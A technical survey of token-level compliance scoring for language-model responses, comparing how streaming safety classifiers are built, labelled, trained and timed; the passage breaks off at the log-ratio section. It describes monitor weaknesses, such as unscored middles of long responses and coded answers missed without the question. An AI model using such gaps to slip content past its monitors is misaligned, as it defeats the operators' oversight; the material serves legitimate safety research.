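# Scoring each token of a response for compliance with written principles: methods, detection and failures

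## What a score on a single token can mean

A large language model writes its answer one token at a time, each a word or part of a word. At each step, it uses the prompt and the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then picks one and adds it to the text. Token-level compliance scoring assigns another number to each position in the answer, and people read that number as evidence that the text follows or breaks a written rule. Unlike a single grade for the whole answer, token scores could help stop a bad answer partway through and identify the words that break the rule.

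Published systems define a single token's score in at least three ways, and the same token can score near zero under one definition and near one under another.

Suppose a company runs a medical assistant under three rules:

- R1: do not insult the user.
- R2: do not state a dose unless the operator says the users are clinicians.
- R3: when stating a dose, tell the reader to confirm it with a pharmacist.

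The operator is the business that builds a product on the model, not the person typing into it. If the assistant writes "take 50 mg twice a day" in an answer that never names the medicine, the rule being scored determines whether that is a violation and at which word it occurs.

### What the model has seen at a given token

Write $x$ for the prompt, including the operator's instructions, and $r_1, \dots, r_T$ for the tokens of the response. The prefix $r_{\le t}$ is the response from its first token up to token $t$, and $r_{<t}$ is the same thing without token $t$. The probability of a whole response is then a product of one-token predictions:

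$$P(r \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(r_t \mid x, r_{<t})$$

At each position the network builds an internal state $h_t$, a long list of numbers from which it predicts the next token. The networks behind most chatbots are causal, which means that the computation at position $t$ uses only the prompt and the response so far, $r_{\le t}$. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) uses this property in an open classifier that checks responses for harm as they stream to the user. The classifier adds a scoring head, a small layer that turns $h_t$ into a score, to a language model with 0.8 billion parameters, so one pass over the text gives a verdict on every prefix. Of the model's 24 layers, 18 pass a fixed-size running state from each token to the next and 6 draw on earlier positions directly, but none use later tokens.

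The state may well contain a guess about what comes next, since the network is built to predict the next token, but it cannot contain what actually comes next. Running a causal scorer over the finished answer doesn't help either, because the score at "50" is the same as it was mid-stream. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a filter that may therefore cut off the phrase "how to overdose" at its last word, even though the passage is about preventing overdoses. Lenin and colleagues give the example of the opening "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which can continue as a refusal, a textbook overview or a working procedure.

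Some scorers use the text both before and after each token. *NLRG at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021) describes an entry to a shared task on finding the exact characters that make an online comment toxic, and its models build on BERT, a network that takes in the whole text at once. This approach suits a comment that has already been posted, but an answer still being written has no later tokens to use.

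### Principles, constitutions and whole-response grades

A principle is a rule in natural language that the response should follow, and a constitution is a set of principles. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study of Anthropic's filters against prompts that trick a model into giving dangerous help, uses "constitution" for a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content, such as "Listing common medications" (permitted) and "Purifying restricted chemicals" (restricted). However, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*, reported that Anthropic was moving away from a simple list of rules in the constitution for its Claude models. A list is more convenient for scoring because each score has to measure something definite.

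A general rule needs some rewriting before a model can apply it. *C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) starts from items such as "The AI should always avoid sharing personal user data", restates each one as a sentence about what the assistant should do, and then turns it into an instruction to an evaluating model, such as "Choose the response that does not disclose any personal information". The model uses this instruction to compare two finished responses, and the instruction doesn't refer to any particular place in the text.

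Scoring one response works much the same way. In *Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model drafts an answer with the constitution in its prompt, rates the draft against each principle from 1 to 5, and rewrites it if any principle scores below 3. High scores on the other principles can't make up for one below 3. In the paper's worked example, a user asks where to buy a gun. The draft gets 4 for staying within its role, 4 for concision, 3 for asking about missing context and 2 for considering all perspectives, and the 2 triggers a rewrite.

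Bell and colleagues had a stronger model, GPT-4.1, grade the responses on the same scale, and they counted grades of 1 and 2 as violations. With GPT-4.1-Mini on one set of prompts, rewriting raised the average grade only from 4.55 to 4.65 but cut the share of violations from 7.7% to 3.5%. They also asked 50 people to grade responses. On whether a response was a violation, the judge model agreed with people 89% of the time under one constitution and 81% under the other, while people agreed with each other 85% and 80% of the time. The judge is therefore about as good as another person, but somewhere between a tenth and a fifth of the verdicts are open to dispute even before anyone asks which token caused the violation.

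If the medical assistant's users are members of the public and the answer never mentions a pharmacist, a grader of this kind might give it 5 for R1, 1 for R2 and 1 for R3. Those grades look right, but the two 1s are for different kinds of failure, and the difference matters a good deal when the score has to be assigned to a token.

When a response breaks R1, a reviewer can point to the insult, and deleting it fixes the response. A reviewer can also point to the dose under R2, but whether it is a violation depends on who is asking. On a hospital ward where the operator has said that the users are clinicians, the same six words comply, so the deciding evidence is in $x$, not $r$. Rules like this fit how the large developers divide authority. Anthropic treats operators and end users as separate parties in its constitution for Claude. OpenAI (2025), in its specification for model behavior, has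 its models follow developers' instructions except in certain categories that call for refusal or a safer answer.

R3 is different again because a response breaks it by leaving something out, so a scorer working token by token has no token to mark as the violation. Bell and colleagues' constitutions contain principles of this kind, such as "Include a historical parallel from a non-Western context." A grader that has the finished response can check these like any other principle.

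### Passage scores, prefix scores and forecasts

Fix one principle. The most literal thing a token score can mean is the probability that this token belongs to the offending passage. If $S$ is the set of positions in that passage, the passage score is

$$a_t = P(t \in S \mid x, r_{\le t})$$

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition for invented facts rather than broken rules. Its detector gives each token a probability of being part of a hallucinated entity, such as a made-up name, date or citation. For the training data, a language model with web search marked which entities had support, and each token took the label of the entity around it. These labels are coarse because every token in a bad span counts as hallucinated, even if only part of the span is wrong, such as the final "02" in "born in 2002".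 Obeso and colleagues therefore add a term to the training objective that rewards the detector if at least one token in a bad span scores high, and in testing they judge each entity by its highest-scoring token.

A prefix score is the probability that the text so far already violates the principle:

$$b_t = P(r_{\le t} \text{ violates} \mid x, r_{\le t})$$

HaloGuard 2.0 uses this definition with "unsafe" in place of "violates". (Its printed formula leaves token $t$ out of the prefix, but $h_t$ depends on that token, so the index should be $r_{\le t}$.) The training labels are 0 before the onset, the first position at which the response violates the principle, and 1 from there to the end, even if the later sentences are innocent. The scorer has the whole prefix, so the probability expresses uncertainty about the verdict, such as whether a phrase counts as a dose or an insult.

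The forecast is the probability that the finished response will violate the principle. If the verdict on a complete text is treated as settled, the forecast is a sum over all possible endings $e$:

$$c_t = P(r_{1:T} \text{ violates} \mid x, r_{\le t}) = \sum_{e} P(e \mid x, r_{\le t}) \, \mathbf{1}[\, r_{\le t}\, e \text{ violates} \,]$$

Sharma and colleagues train their output classifier to estimate $P(y = 1)$ from each prefix, where $y$ is a label for whether the full sequence is harmful. Unlike a prefix score, this forecast depends on which model will write the ending, because it includes $P(e \mid x, r_{\le t})$, the probability of each ending $e$. The same prefix can therefore have very different forecasts for a cautious model and a reckless one, and a classifier's forecasts reflect the endings that were common in its training data.

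When later text cannot repair a violation, $b_t \le c_t$ at every token, because every continuation of a violating prefix also violates. The two are equal at the last token, where the prefix is the whole response. The passage score can't exceed the forecast $c_t$ either, since a response violates if any passage in it does.

Here are invented numbers for R2. The users are members of the public, each word counts as one token, and after giving the dose the assistant writes "Drink plenty of water".

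| Token | Passage score | Prefix score | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| take | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| mg | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| twice | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| a | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| day | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Drink | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

At "take" the assistant has done nothing wrong, so the prefix score is close to zero. The forecast is already 0.60, because the user asked how much to take and this assistant tends to answer such questions with a figure. At "50" the prefix score is still below 0.5, because the text could continue "50 minutes before a meal". At "Drink" the offending passage is over and the passage score drops sharply, while the other two stay high because the response already contains a violation. A filter with a cut-off of 0.5 would stop the answer at "take" on the forecast, at "50" on the passage score and at "mg" on the prefix score,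 by which time the reader may have the figure. All three scores are correct at every token, because they measure different things.

Under R3 the order can reverse. An answer that ended at "day" would break the rule, so a score for the prefix as it stands might be 0.95. But if the assistant nearly always adds the line about the pharmacist in its next sentence, the forecast is perhaps 0.10. The passage score has no passage to refer to.

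### What happens when the definitions get mixed

The Qwen team at Alibaba had to deal with the difference between forecasts and prefix scores when it built Qwen3Guard, a family of safety classifiers. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes how the team looked for the first unsafe token in each unsafe training response. It cut the response after every token, had several language models continue from there, and flagged the prefix if at least 85% of the completed responses were unsafe or controversial. This forecast overstated the risk of harmless tokens, because models can go on to write something harmful whatever the last token was. The team therefore had a second model judge each flagged prefix, with instructions to consider only the existing text and not predict the rest. A token counted as unsafe only if both checks found it unsafe.

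Work on mathematical reasoning shows the effects of this confusion more clearly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) distinguishes process reward models, which rate the steps of a solution, from outcome reward models, whose training labels repeat the final result at every token. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained models to rate steps using labels from three sources. The first set of labels measured how often sampled continuations from a given step reached the right answer. The second came from a language model that judged each step directly, and the third from human annotators.

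On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution, the model trained on continuation labels scored 40.1. The model trained on a judge's labels for the same 860,000 samples scored 46.5, and the one trained on human labels scored 56.5 with fewer than a third as many samples. (The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on solutions with an error and accuracy on solutions without one.) Zhang and colleagues attribute the first model's lower score to the sampled continuations, which can reach a right answer from a wrong step or a wrong answer from a right one. When the task was to pick the best of eight finished solutions, the order reversed, with average accuracies of 65.9, 65.3 and 64.9. Those gaps are too small to be strong evidence, but they give no sign that continuation labels make a model worse at picking a good final answer, even though they make it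 worse at finding the error. These models scored steps of a proof, not tokens of advice, but labelling tokens by sampling endings could introduce the same errors.

The formulas above apply to one principle at a time, so the assistant in the medical example would need three scores at each token. Most published scorers give only one. HaloGuard 2.0 organises its training data by a constitution of 46 policies, but its head returns a single probability of "unsafe". Sharma and colleagues' classifier also returns one probability of harm. Qwen3Guard's streaming version adds a category of harm, which is closer to scoring each principle, but the developer, not the operator, defines the categories. A general harm scorer would probably not flag a dose of 50 mg, which is ordinary medical information, even if it violates R2.

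### What people do with the scores

Token scores have four main uses. The most direct is stopping a response, as in Sharma and colleagues' system, which blocks the output as soon as the score at a token passes a threshold. Scores can also steer the choice of the next token towards continuations that comply, as in the principle-guided decoding that Bell and colleagues list among the alternatives to their own method. In training, scores can reward or penalise parts of an answer, so that the model learns which parts of a bad answer to change. Finally, scores can mark passages for a reviewer. Obeso and colleagues display theirs as yellow highlights that grow stronger with the score. Only a passage score suits this use, because a prefix score would highlight everything after the dose, including the advice about water.

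## Classifiers that score every prefix of a response

The usual way to score every token is to train a classifier. Developers label each token in a set of finished responses, attach a scoring head to a language model, and adjust the weights until the head's output at each position is close to the label there. The heads are similar across systems, so whether the output is a passage score, a prefix score or a forecast depends mostly on the labels.

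### Labelling the tokens

The method that requires the least labeling is to judge the whole response once and copy the verdict to every prefix. Sharma and colleagues did this for the output classifier they described in January 2025. They had a model without safety training write requests in each category of their constitution, then write harmful and harmless answers to them. They enlarged the set with translations, paraphrases and known jailbreaks. If an answer was harmful, the target was 1 at every token, including the first.

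Labelling an opening "To" or "The" as harmful looks like a mistake, but the errors average out. Suppose that a fraction $q$ of the training responses that begin with a certain prefix turn out to be harmful. If the classifier outputs the probability $p$ at that prefix, its average penalty there under the standard loss is

$$-q \log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

which is smallest when $p = q$. The classifier therefore does best by outputting the share of such responses that end up harmful, which is the forecast. Long prefixes hardly ever repeat in the data, so in practice the network has to estimate $q$ from similar ones.

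In HaloGuard 2.0, the labels switch from 0 to 1 only at the onset of unsafe content, so labeling a response requires finding that onset. For most of their data, Lenin and colleagues asked a judge model to quote the first span that makes the response unsafe, then searched for the quote in the response to get its position. They excluded a response from the loss when two judges disagreed about it. For a later batch, they had the harmless opening and the harmful continuation written separately, so they knew exactly where the harmful part began.

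Onset labels train a classifier to score prefixes, but the scores rise slightly early. Lenin and colleagues place the onset at the first character of the offending span. If a judge quotes "take 50 mg twice a day" as the violation of R2, the label switches to 1 at "take", before the text states a dose. If the judge quotes only "50 mg", the label switches one word later. The classifier therefore learns to match where the judge tends to start quotes.

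The Qwen team's method for Qwen3Guard-Stream samples continuations after every token and then has a judge check the flagged prefixes, which puts the switch later. Most continuations from "take" may well go on to give a dose, but a judge that looks only at the existing text has no reason to object before "mg". This method also gives a prefix score, but a tighter one. It takes a lot of compute, since even a single continuation from each of three models would mean 900 extra generations for a 300-token response.

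Annotators can also mark the tokens directly. The Streaming Content Monitor, a 2025 classifier, depends on such labels. Its dataset, FineHarm, consists of 29,000 prompts and responses from several models with annotations on individual tokens, according to *Kelp* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025). If annotators mark only the harmful words, the classifier learns a passage score. *NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that token labels cost too much and are subjective, because whether a token is harmful often depends on distant text, and that these problems are likely to be worst in specialist fields such as law and medicine. In the dose example, two careful annotators could easily disagree about whether "take" and "twice a day" belong to the violation.

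Suppose the medical assistant tells a member of the public "You can take 50 mg twice a day. Drink plenty of water." With one token per word, the four methods would give these labels for R2:

| Token | Copied verdict | Onset at start of span | Sampling and judge | Marked words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| can | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| take | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 50 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| mg | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| day | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
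| Drink | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *Score it teaches* | *Forecast* | *Prefix score, slightly early* | *Prefix score* | *Passage score* |

These differences matter only if the training responses contain harmless text before the harm, and most of the unsafe responses in HaloGuard's first corpus did not. Of 144,721 unsafe responses, 141,599 were harmful from the first token, because models with reduced safety training tend to start answering straight away. For those 98%, onset labels and copied labels both mark every token as 1. A classifier can fit such data using the prompt alone, and Lenin and colleagues found that theirs largely did. On responses that became harmful partway through, its first alarm typically came 40 tokens before the onset.

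Their multilingual model has the same problem by design. It is trained on about 1.06 million responses in 17 languages with only one label each, so Lenin and colleagues treat every unsafe response outside English as unsafe from its first token. Its score is therefore closer to a forecast of whether the full response will be unsafe, while the English model, which has the same architecture and a similar name, is meant to score only the prefix so far.

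### The scoring head and what it can see

HaloGuard's head multiplies the internal state $h_t$, which has 1,024 entries, by a small matrix and turns the two resulting numbers into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_t = \text{softmax}(W h_t + b)_{\text{unsafe}}, \qquad W \in \mathbb{R}^{2 \times 1024}$$

The linear head has 2,050 parameters, on top of a network with 0.8 billion. The network trains along with the head, so nearly all of the learning happens in the network. The company's earlier classifier for prompts, HaloGuard 1.0, generates its verdict as text instead. Doing that after every token would take several generation steps each time, whereas the linear head needs one pass.

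Even a head this simple can go wrong at the start of training. The entries of $h_t$ in this network have a typical size of about 4.2. The usual random starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.02, so the head's raw outputs have a standard deviation of $0.02 \times 4.2 \times \sqrt{1024} \approx 2.7$, and the untrained classifier assigns random probabilities, many of them close to 0 or 1. In Lenin and colleagues' runs, the first update was then so large that the model collapsed to giving the same answer everywhere. They fixed this by starting the head at zero, which gives every token a probability of one half.

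The head can only use what is in the network's input. HaloGuard's input begins with a paragraph defining safe and unsafe responses and a list of 27 categories from its constitution, followed by the user's prompt and the response. Sharma and colleagues' output classifier receives only the output. It can miss coded answers that look innocent without the question, so they trained a separate input classifier to block requests for such answers.

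Neither design has an obvious place for the operator's instructions, which determine whether a dose breaks R2. A deployer could paste them into HaloGuard's prompt field, but the classifier would need training examples in which such instructions change the verdict.

### Two losses

Write $z_t$ for the single number that Sharma and colleagues' head produces at token $t$, $y$ for the label of the whole response, and BCE for binary cross-entropy, the penalty whose average appears above. Their classifier minimises

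$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}(r_{1:T}) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{BCE}(y, p_t)$$

The first term, weighted by $\lambda$, is the ordinary next-token prediction loss. It maintains the network's ability to model text while it learns to classify. The second term pulls the probability at every prefix towards the response's label.

Sharma and colleagues could compute $p_t$ directly as $p_t = \sigma(z_t)$, where the sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, or as a running maximum, $p_t = \max_{\tau \le t} \sigma(z_\tau)$. With the direct score, every position gets its own correction and training is stable. But if the score jumps to 0.9 at token 20 and falls back to 0.1 at token 21, the system has already stopped the response. The running maximum, which never falls, fits this use better. However, it corrects only the highest-scoring position so far, which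 can make training unstable.

They therefore start with one and move gradually to the other:

$$p_t = (1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_t) + \omega \max_{\tau \le t} \sigma(z_\tau)$$

The weight $\omega$ increases linearly from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. Ending training on the running maximum improved performance.

Using the running maximum instead of the direct probability greatly increases the loss from early scores that are too high. Take a harmless response of 200 tokens on which the score spikes to 0.6 at token 20 and stays near zero elsewhere. With the direct probability, the spike adds $-\ln 0.4 \approx 0.92$ to the loss once. With the running maximum, it adds 0.92 at each of the 181 tokens from there to the end, or about 166 in total. An early score that is too low on a harmful response adds the same loss either way. So if there is a 60% chance of harm at some prefix and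 the next sentence will probably show whether the response is harmful, the best score is below 0.6. The trained classifier should therefore raise its score somewhat later than a pure forecast would, even though its labels are forecast labels.

HaloGuard's loss is built to get the timing right. With $y_t$ for the label of token $t$ and CE for the same cross-entropy penalty, it is a weighted average over tokens:

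$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{\sum_t w_t} \sum_t w_t\, \text{CE}(y_t, p_t)$$

The weight $w_t$ is $\lambda$ for tokens within 16 places of the onset and 1 for all others. This $\lambda$, which is not the constant in Sharma and colleagues' formula, is 5 in the first phase of training and 3 in the second. The extra weight applies only to responses that turn from safe to unsafe partway through. In a 300-token response with its onset in the middle, the 33 tokens around the onset would make up 11% of the loss with equal weights, but make up 38% with $\lambda = 5$. The sums leave out prompt tokens, responses on which the judges disagreed, and unsafe responses whose harmful part was lost in truncation.

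### HaloGuard's second phase and the averaged model

Extra weight near the onset did little in the first phase, because only 2% of the unsafe responses had an onset to weight. Training on those 478,532 responses gave an F1 of 72.8, averaged over six English benchmarks. (F1 is the harmonic mean of two shares: how many of the alarms are right, and how many of the violations raise an alarm.)

For the second phase, Lenin and colleagues reviewed the first model's errors and generated 106,043 new responses to target them. Every safe response has an unsafe counterpart that answers the same prompt in similar words and at similar length. The same generator writes both, so the classifier can't separate safe from unsafe by recognising the generator. About half of the unsafe responses open with harmless text. An early trial showed that the unsafe counterparts were necessary. When Lenin and colleagues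 relabelled 19,033 borderline responses as safe without adding counterparts, the false-alarm rate halved, but the share of harmful material the model caught fell by 17 percentage points, apparently because it had started to classify whole topics as safe.

They then trained a copy of the first model on the new data alone. By itself this made things worse: in an early round the copy scored 69.1 on the benchmarks, and a model trained from scratch on both datasets scored 70.7. What worked was to average the two models, weight by weight:

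$$\theta_{\text{released}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\theta_{\text{first}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\theta_{\text{second}}$$

The released average scores 83.6. According to Lenin and colleagues, the second model had learned to use the response, but its scores fell in such a narrow range that no single threshold separated safe from unsafe well. Averaging restored the range and kept most of the correction.

The equal average was also less accurate on timing. In one round, the second model alone had an onset recall, their measure of catching harm that begins mid-response, of 72.6%, compared with 47.6% for the average. Its F1 was lower, at 76.3 compared with 81.0. An operator who cares most about stopping a response early might prefer the second model, which they didn't release.

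Lenin and colleagues work for Astroware AI, which publishes HaloGuard, and they made all of these measurements themselves. Some of the errors they used to guide the second phase came from the same six benchmarks, so the gain from 72.8 to 83.6 is probably larger than a new user would see on unfamiliar traffic, even though they kept copies and near-copies of benchmark items out of the training data.

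### Running a scorer beside the generator

HaloGuard's vendor reports a scoring time of 0.37 milliseconds per token per stream. This is the 23.7 ms that one Nvidia H100 graphics processor takes to run a scoring step on 64 responses at once, divided by 64. The figure helps estimate how much hardware the scorer needs, but each token's verdict still takes 23.7 ms to arrive. A step with only one response takes almost as long, 22.2 ms.

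Readers may not notice the delay, because HaloGuard scores one token while the main model is producing the next. It delays the text only if the main model generates more than about 42 tokens a second. Each step takes between 22 and 23 ms after 128, 512 and 1,024 tokens, because most of the network's layers carry a fixed-size state. However, the classifier was trained on inputs of at most 2,048 tokens. For longer responses, it scores one window at the start and one at the end. Together these cover roughly twice that length, so the middle of anything longer goes unscored.

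Sharma and colleagues first used versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model they were guarding, as classifiers. They later switched to the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku, and estimated that the input and output classifiers together then added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Using a second large model as the guard can add far more. *PGuard* (2026), a report by a research group at Alibaba, puts the total cost at up to 2.7 times that of the unguarded model.

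### Using the guarded model's own states

The model that writes the response already computes an internal state at every token. A scoring head can use that state as its input, so the system doesn't need to run a second network. The model's weights stay frozen, so its responses don't change unless the system acts on a score.

Li and colleagues, from the same Alibaba group, built Kelp on this idea. The states of a frozen model serve to predict the next word, so a single one may be a poor guide to whether the answer as a whole has gone wrong. Kelp therefore keeps a running memory $s_t$. At each token it works out a candidate memory $\hat{s}_t$ from the new state and the old memory, then mixes the two:

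$$s_t = (1 - g_t) \odot s_{t-1} + g_t \odot \hat{s}_t$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The head also computes the gate $g_t$, whose entries lie between 0 and 1, from the new state and the old memory. An entry near 1 overwrites the memory, and an entry near 0 leaves it alone. The starting memory $s_0$ comes from a summary of the prompt. After each update, Kelp pushes the memory further in the direction it just moved, but in use the push is 1/2048 of the last change, so it can't matter much. A linear layer turns $s_t$ into the score.

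Kelp trains with one label per response, as Sharma and colleagues' classifier does, but it doesn't copy that label to every token. Li and colleagues assume that a harmful response starts out harmless. Their loss pulls the first ten tokens towards "safe" and the last ten towards the response's own label. Between these anchors it penalises any change in the score from one token to the next, and it penalises falls a second time:

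$$\text{mean}\,|u_t - u_{t-1}| \quad\text{and}\quad \text{mean}\,\max(0,\; u_{t-1} - u_t)$$

where $u_t$ is the score for harm. (Their printed formula has the second difference the other way round. That would penalise rises, which contradicts their own description.)

This loss doesn't specify where the score should rise. If the score never falls, its total change is the last value minus the first, so a jump at token 30 adds the same amount to the loss as a jump at token 200. The head has to learn the position from the states, using whatever separates harmful responses from harmless ones in the training data. The result resembles a prefix score with a learned onset.

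The weak point is the assumption that unsafe responses open harmlessly, which nearly all of the unsafe responses in HaloGuard's first corpus would violate. Short answers violate it completely. If "take 50 mg twice a day" is the whole answer, each of its six tokens is among both the first ten and the last ten, so the loss pushes its score towards both "safe" and "unsafe".

The anchors do help on longer responses. Li and colleagues compared versions of the head on prompts from WildGuard, a safety dataset, and computed F1 in two ways. One uses the score at the last token, and the other flags a response if any token's score crosses the threshold.

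| Head and training signal | F1, last token | F1, any token |
|---|---|---|
| No memory, label on last token only | 0.241 | 0.498 |
| Memory, label on last token only | 0.843 | 0.509 |
| No memory, anchored loss | 0.667 | 0.412 |
| Memory, anchored loss | 0.846 | 0.833 |

A head with memory gives a good final verdict even when trained only on a last-token label, but its scores at earlier tokens are unreliable. The anchored loss fixes this. The gain is smaller on another set of prompts, S-Eval, where the head with memory and a last-token label already reached 0.901 on the any-token measure and the anchors raised it to 0.925.

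Kelp has 20 million parameters. Running it increased the time to generate 1,024 tokens from 22.68 to 23.10 seconds, which is 1.9% or about 0.4 ms a token. However, each guarded model needs its own head. Li and colleagues trained on responses from the guarded models themselves, and for their benchmark they collected 268,000 prompts and responses from ten open models. When they trained the head for Qwen3-8B on text by the larger Qwen3-14B, it did almost as well as when trained on Qwen3-8B's own text. Training it on text by a Llama model worked noticeably worse.

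PGuard takes states from several layers of the guarded model. At each token it gives every chosen layer $i$ a weight and adds up the weighted states:

$$x_t = \sum_i g_{t,i}\, h_t^{(i)}$$

The weights sum to one, and the head recomputes them at each position, so one token can draw mostly on a middle layer and the next on a late one. The next stage has three versions. The first classifies $x_t$ by itself. The second combines the current state with moving averages of past states at several speeds, each of the form $m_t = \alpha h_t + (1-\alpha) m_{t-1}$. The third has a gated memory much like Kelp's.

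Memory helps here too. With Qwen3.5-9B as the guarded model, average F1 on responses across eight text benchmarks was 0.795 without memory, 0.833 with moving averages and 0.860 with the gated memory. Memory also makes the score steadier, which makes it easier to choose a stopping rule. Among the S-Eval responses that the head flagged, about 93% kept a score above 0.5 for at least 50 tokens in a row with moving averages, compared with 60 to 69% without memory.

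*PGuard* labels segments of a conversation, which is coarser than labeling tokens and finer than labeling whole responses. The loss applies only at selected positions near the end of each segment, so no one has to decide which exact word starts the violation. In use, the score at a token is best read as a score for everything up to that point, although it was trained only at those selected positions.

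Much of the slowdown from such a head comes from interrupting the software that runs the main model, and little comes from the arithmetic. PGuard reduced the number of tokens generated per second by between 2.4% and 5.3% before the Alibaba team reworked how it runs, and by at most 2.9% afterwards. One of the changes was to compute a score only at every tenth token while still updating the memory at every token.

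### Scores without token labels or a trained head

Fang and colleagues argue that a network which can judge a finished response must already contain signs of a problem at individual tokens, and that these signs should be readable. NExT-Guard reads them with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an internal state as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Researchers can often match a feature to a recognisable concept.

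The method needs a set of responses with one label each. For every feature $j$, Fang and colleagues record its highest activation in each response and compare the safe and unsafe groups:

$$s_j = \frac{m_j^{+} - m_j^{-}}{d_j^{+} + d_j^{-}}$$

Here $m$ is a group's mean and $d$ its standard deviation, marked with a plus for the unsafe group and a minus for the safe one, so $s_j$ is large if the feature is reliably stronger in unsafe responses. The system keeps the top features, typically 32. A token's score is the sum of these features' activations at that token, each multiplied by its $s_j$. The system stops the response if the score crosses a threshold.

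This score isn't a probability and has no fixed upper limit. It rises on tokens where the features are active and falls afterwards, so it is closest to a passage score. To check the timing, Fang and colleagues had people mark the unsafe tokens in 300 responses. NExT-Guard's alarms clustered near the marked onsets, while Qwen3Guard-Stream and the Streaming Content Monitor tended to stop earlier. But Fang and colleagues chose responses with unsafe spans that were easy to locate, so the test provides little evidence about gradual or disputed violations.

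Fang and colleagues call the method training-free because public autoencoders exist for many base models. But for their main experiments they trained an autoencoder on the states of Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen, a classifier for finished responses, so a second large model has to run alongside the one that writes the answer. They also tried the states of Qwen3-8B, an ordinary chat model, and got F1 scores between 80 and 85 from its middle and late layers. Features from an early layer scored about 20 points lower.

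The Alibaba team tested NExT-Guard on Qwen3-8B with its own thresholds. It scored 0.766 on BeaverTails and 0.779 on Aegis 2.0, two benchmarks that Fang and colleagues had also used. Both scores were about five points below the published results for the main version. On XSTest, whose harmless prompts sound dangerous, the score fell to 0.179, and the method flagged 58% of harmless responses. The team was testing a competitor, and different thresholds might have helped. Still, the low XSTest score suggests that many of the selected features respond to dangerous-sounding topics whether or not the response is harmful.

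### One probability, or one for each principle

HaloGuard outputs a single probability of "unsafe", so when it flags a response, the operator doesn't learn which policy the response broke. Its training data is based on 46 policies, 29 describing harmful content and 17 describing harmless content, with 490 categories and 2,940 subcategories under them. Lenin and colleagues list naming the category as future work. The constitution also counts a rude response as safe if it gives no harmful help, so a guard that followed the constitution perfectly would let every violation of R1 through.

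Adding more outputs would take very little compute. Another head like HaloGuard's adds 2,050 parameters and can use the same state $h_t$. Labelling takes much more work, because somebody has to find the onset separately for each principle. The method of Sharma and colleagues makes this more manageable, since it needs only a new constitution to generate new training data. An operator could in principle write a constitution for R2 alone, with doses for the public as restricted content and doses for clinicians as permitted content, provided that the scorer's input specifies who the users are.

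PGuard scores each category of risk separately. Its taxonomy has 29 categories across nine dimensions, and at each token every category gets its own probability and threshold. An operator can switch groups of categories on or off, or report one kind of content while blocking another. However, the probabilities within a group add up to one, which limits the design's use for scoring principles. If R2 and R3 were in the same group and a response broke both, they couldn't both score 0.9. Principles that a response can break at the same time need independent outputs.

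The accuracy figures for *PGuard*, such as the 0.860 on responses, measure whether it correctly distinguishes safe from unsafe. A response is flagged when any category crosses its threshold, so an unsafe response flagged under the wrong category still counts as correct. Fang and colleagues come closer to testing each category separately. They use single features as detectors for violence, sexual content, privacy and criminal planning, and plot the precision and recall of each. The features that best separate safe from unsafe also tend to be good detectors of one category.

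In *Constitutional Value Potentials*, Che and Wu (2026) score the values in a constitution more directly. They wrote a constitution with 26 clauses covering ten values, and requests that each set two of the values against each other. For example, asking how to remove a wasp nest without a professional sets helpfulness against harmlessness. A judge model rated how well each response preserved each of the two values on a scale from 0 to 100. Che and Wu then looked for a direction in the answering model's internal states that predicts the difference between the two ratings.

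They also asked whether the pairs share a common structure. In their model each value $i$ has a loading $\lambda_i$, and the score for a conflict between values $i$ and $j$ is

$$m_{ij} = (\lambda_i - \lambda_j)^\top A\, \tilde{h}$$

where $\tilde{h}$ is the standardised internal state and $A$ picks out a few directions that all the pairs share. In the simplest version there is one direction, and each loading is a single number. If this works, a developer who has labels for honesty against helpfulness and for privacy against helpfulness can put together a score for honesty against privacy without labelling any examples of it.

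The method works moderately well. Che and Wu measure accuracy as the probability that a randomly chosen violation scores as riskier than a randomly chosen compliant response, where 0.5 is chance level. For pairs whose labels they had held back, average accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.81 across five models. It was highest for conflicts involving helpfulness or autonomy and lower for conflicts between two protective values, such as honesty and privacy. Che and Wu wrote all the requests themselves, only 20 to 50 for each of the ten main pairs.

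Adding labels for the target pair made the scores on three pairs good enough for monitoring. At the last token of the prompt, accuracy was 0.79 to 0.88, compared with 0.68 to 0.70 for a simple classifier that used only the words. A score at that point can only be a forecast, because the model has not written anything yet. Averaging over the first five tokens of the response gave 0.83 to 0.89, and averaging over the whole response gave 0.87 to 0.92.

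They tested only those positions, so the method does not yet score every token, and someone still has to specify which two values conflict. The values are also much broader than an operator's rules. A readout for harmlessness against helpfulness might well change at "take 50 mg twice a day", but it would probably change in much the same way for other risky advice, and it couldn't identify R2 as the rule at stake.

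## Comparing the model's probabilities with and without the principle

A language model can also score text against a principle without labels or a trained head. The model computes the probability of each response token twice, once with the principle in the prompt and once without it. Tokens that are much less likely with the principle are candidate violations. Because principles are ordinary text, each can have its own score.

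### The log-ratio score

Write $C$ for the text of the principle. The log-ratio score of token $r_t$ is

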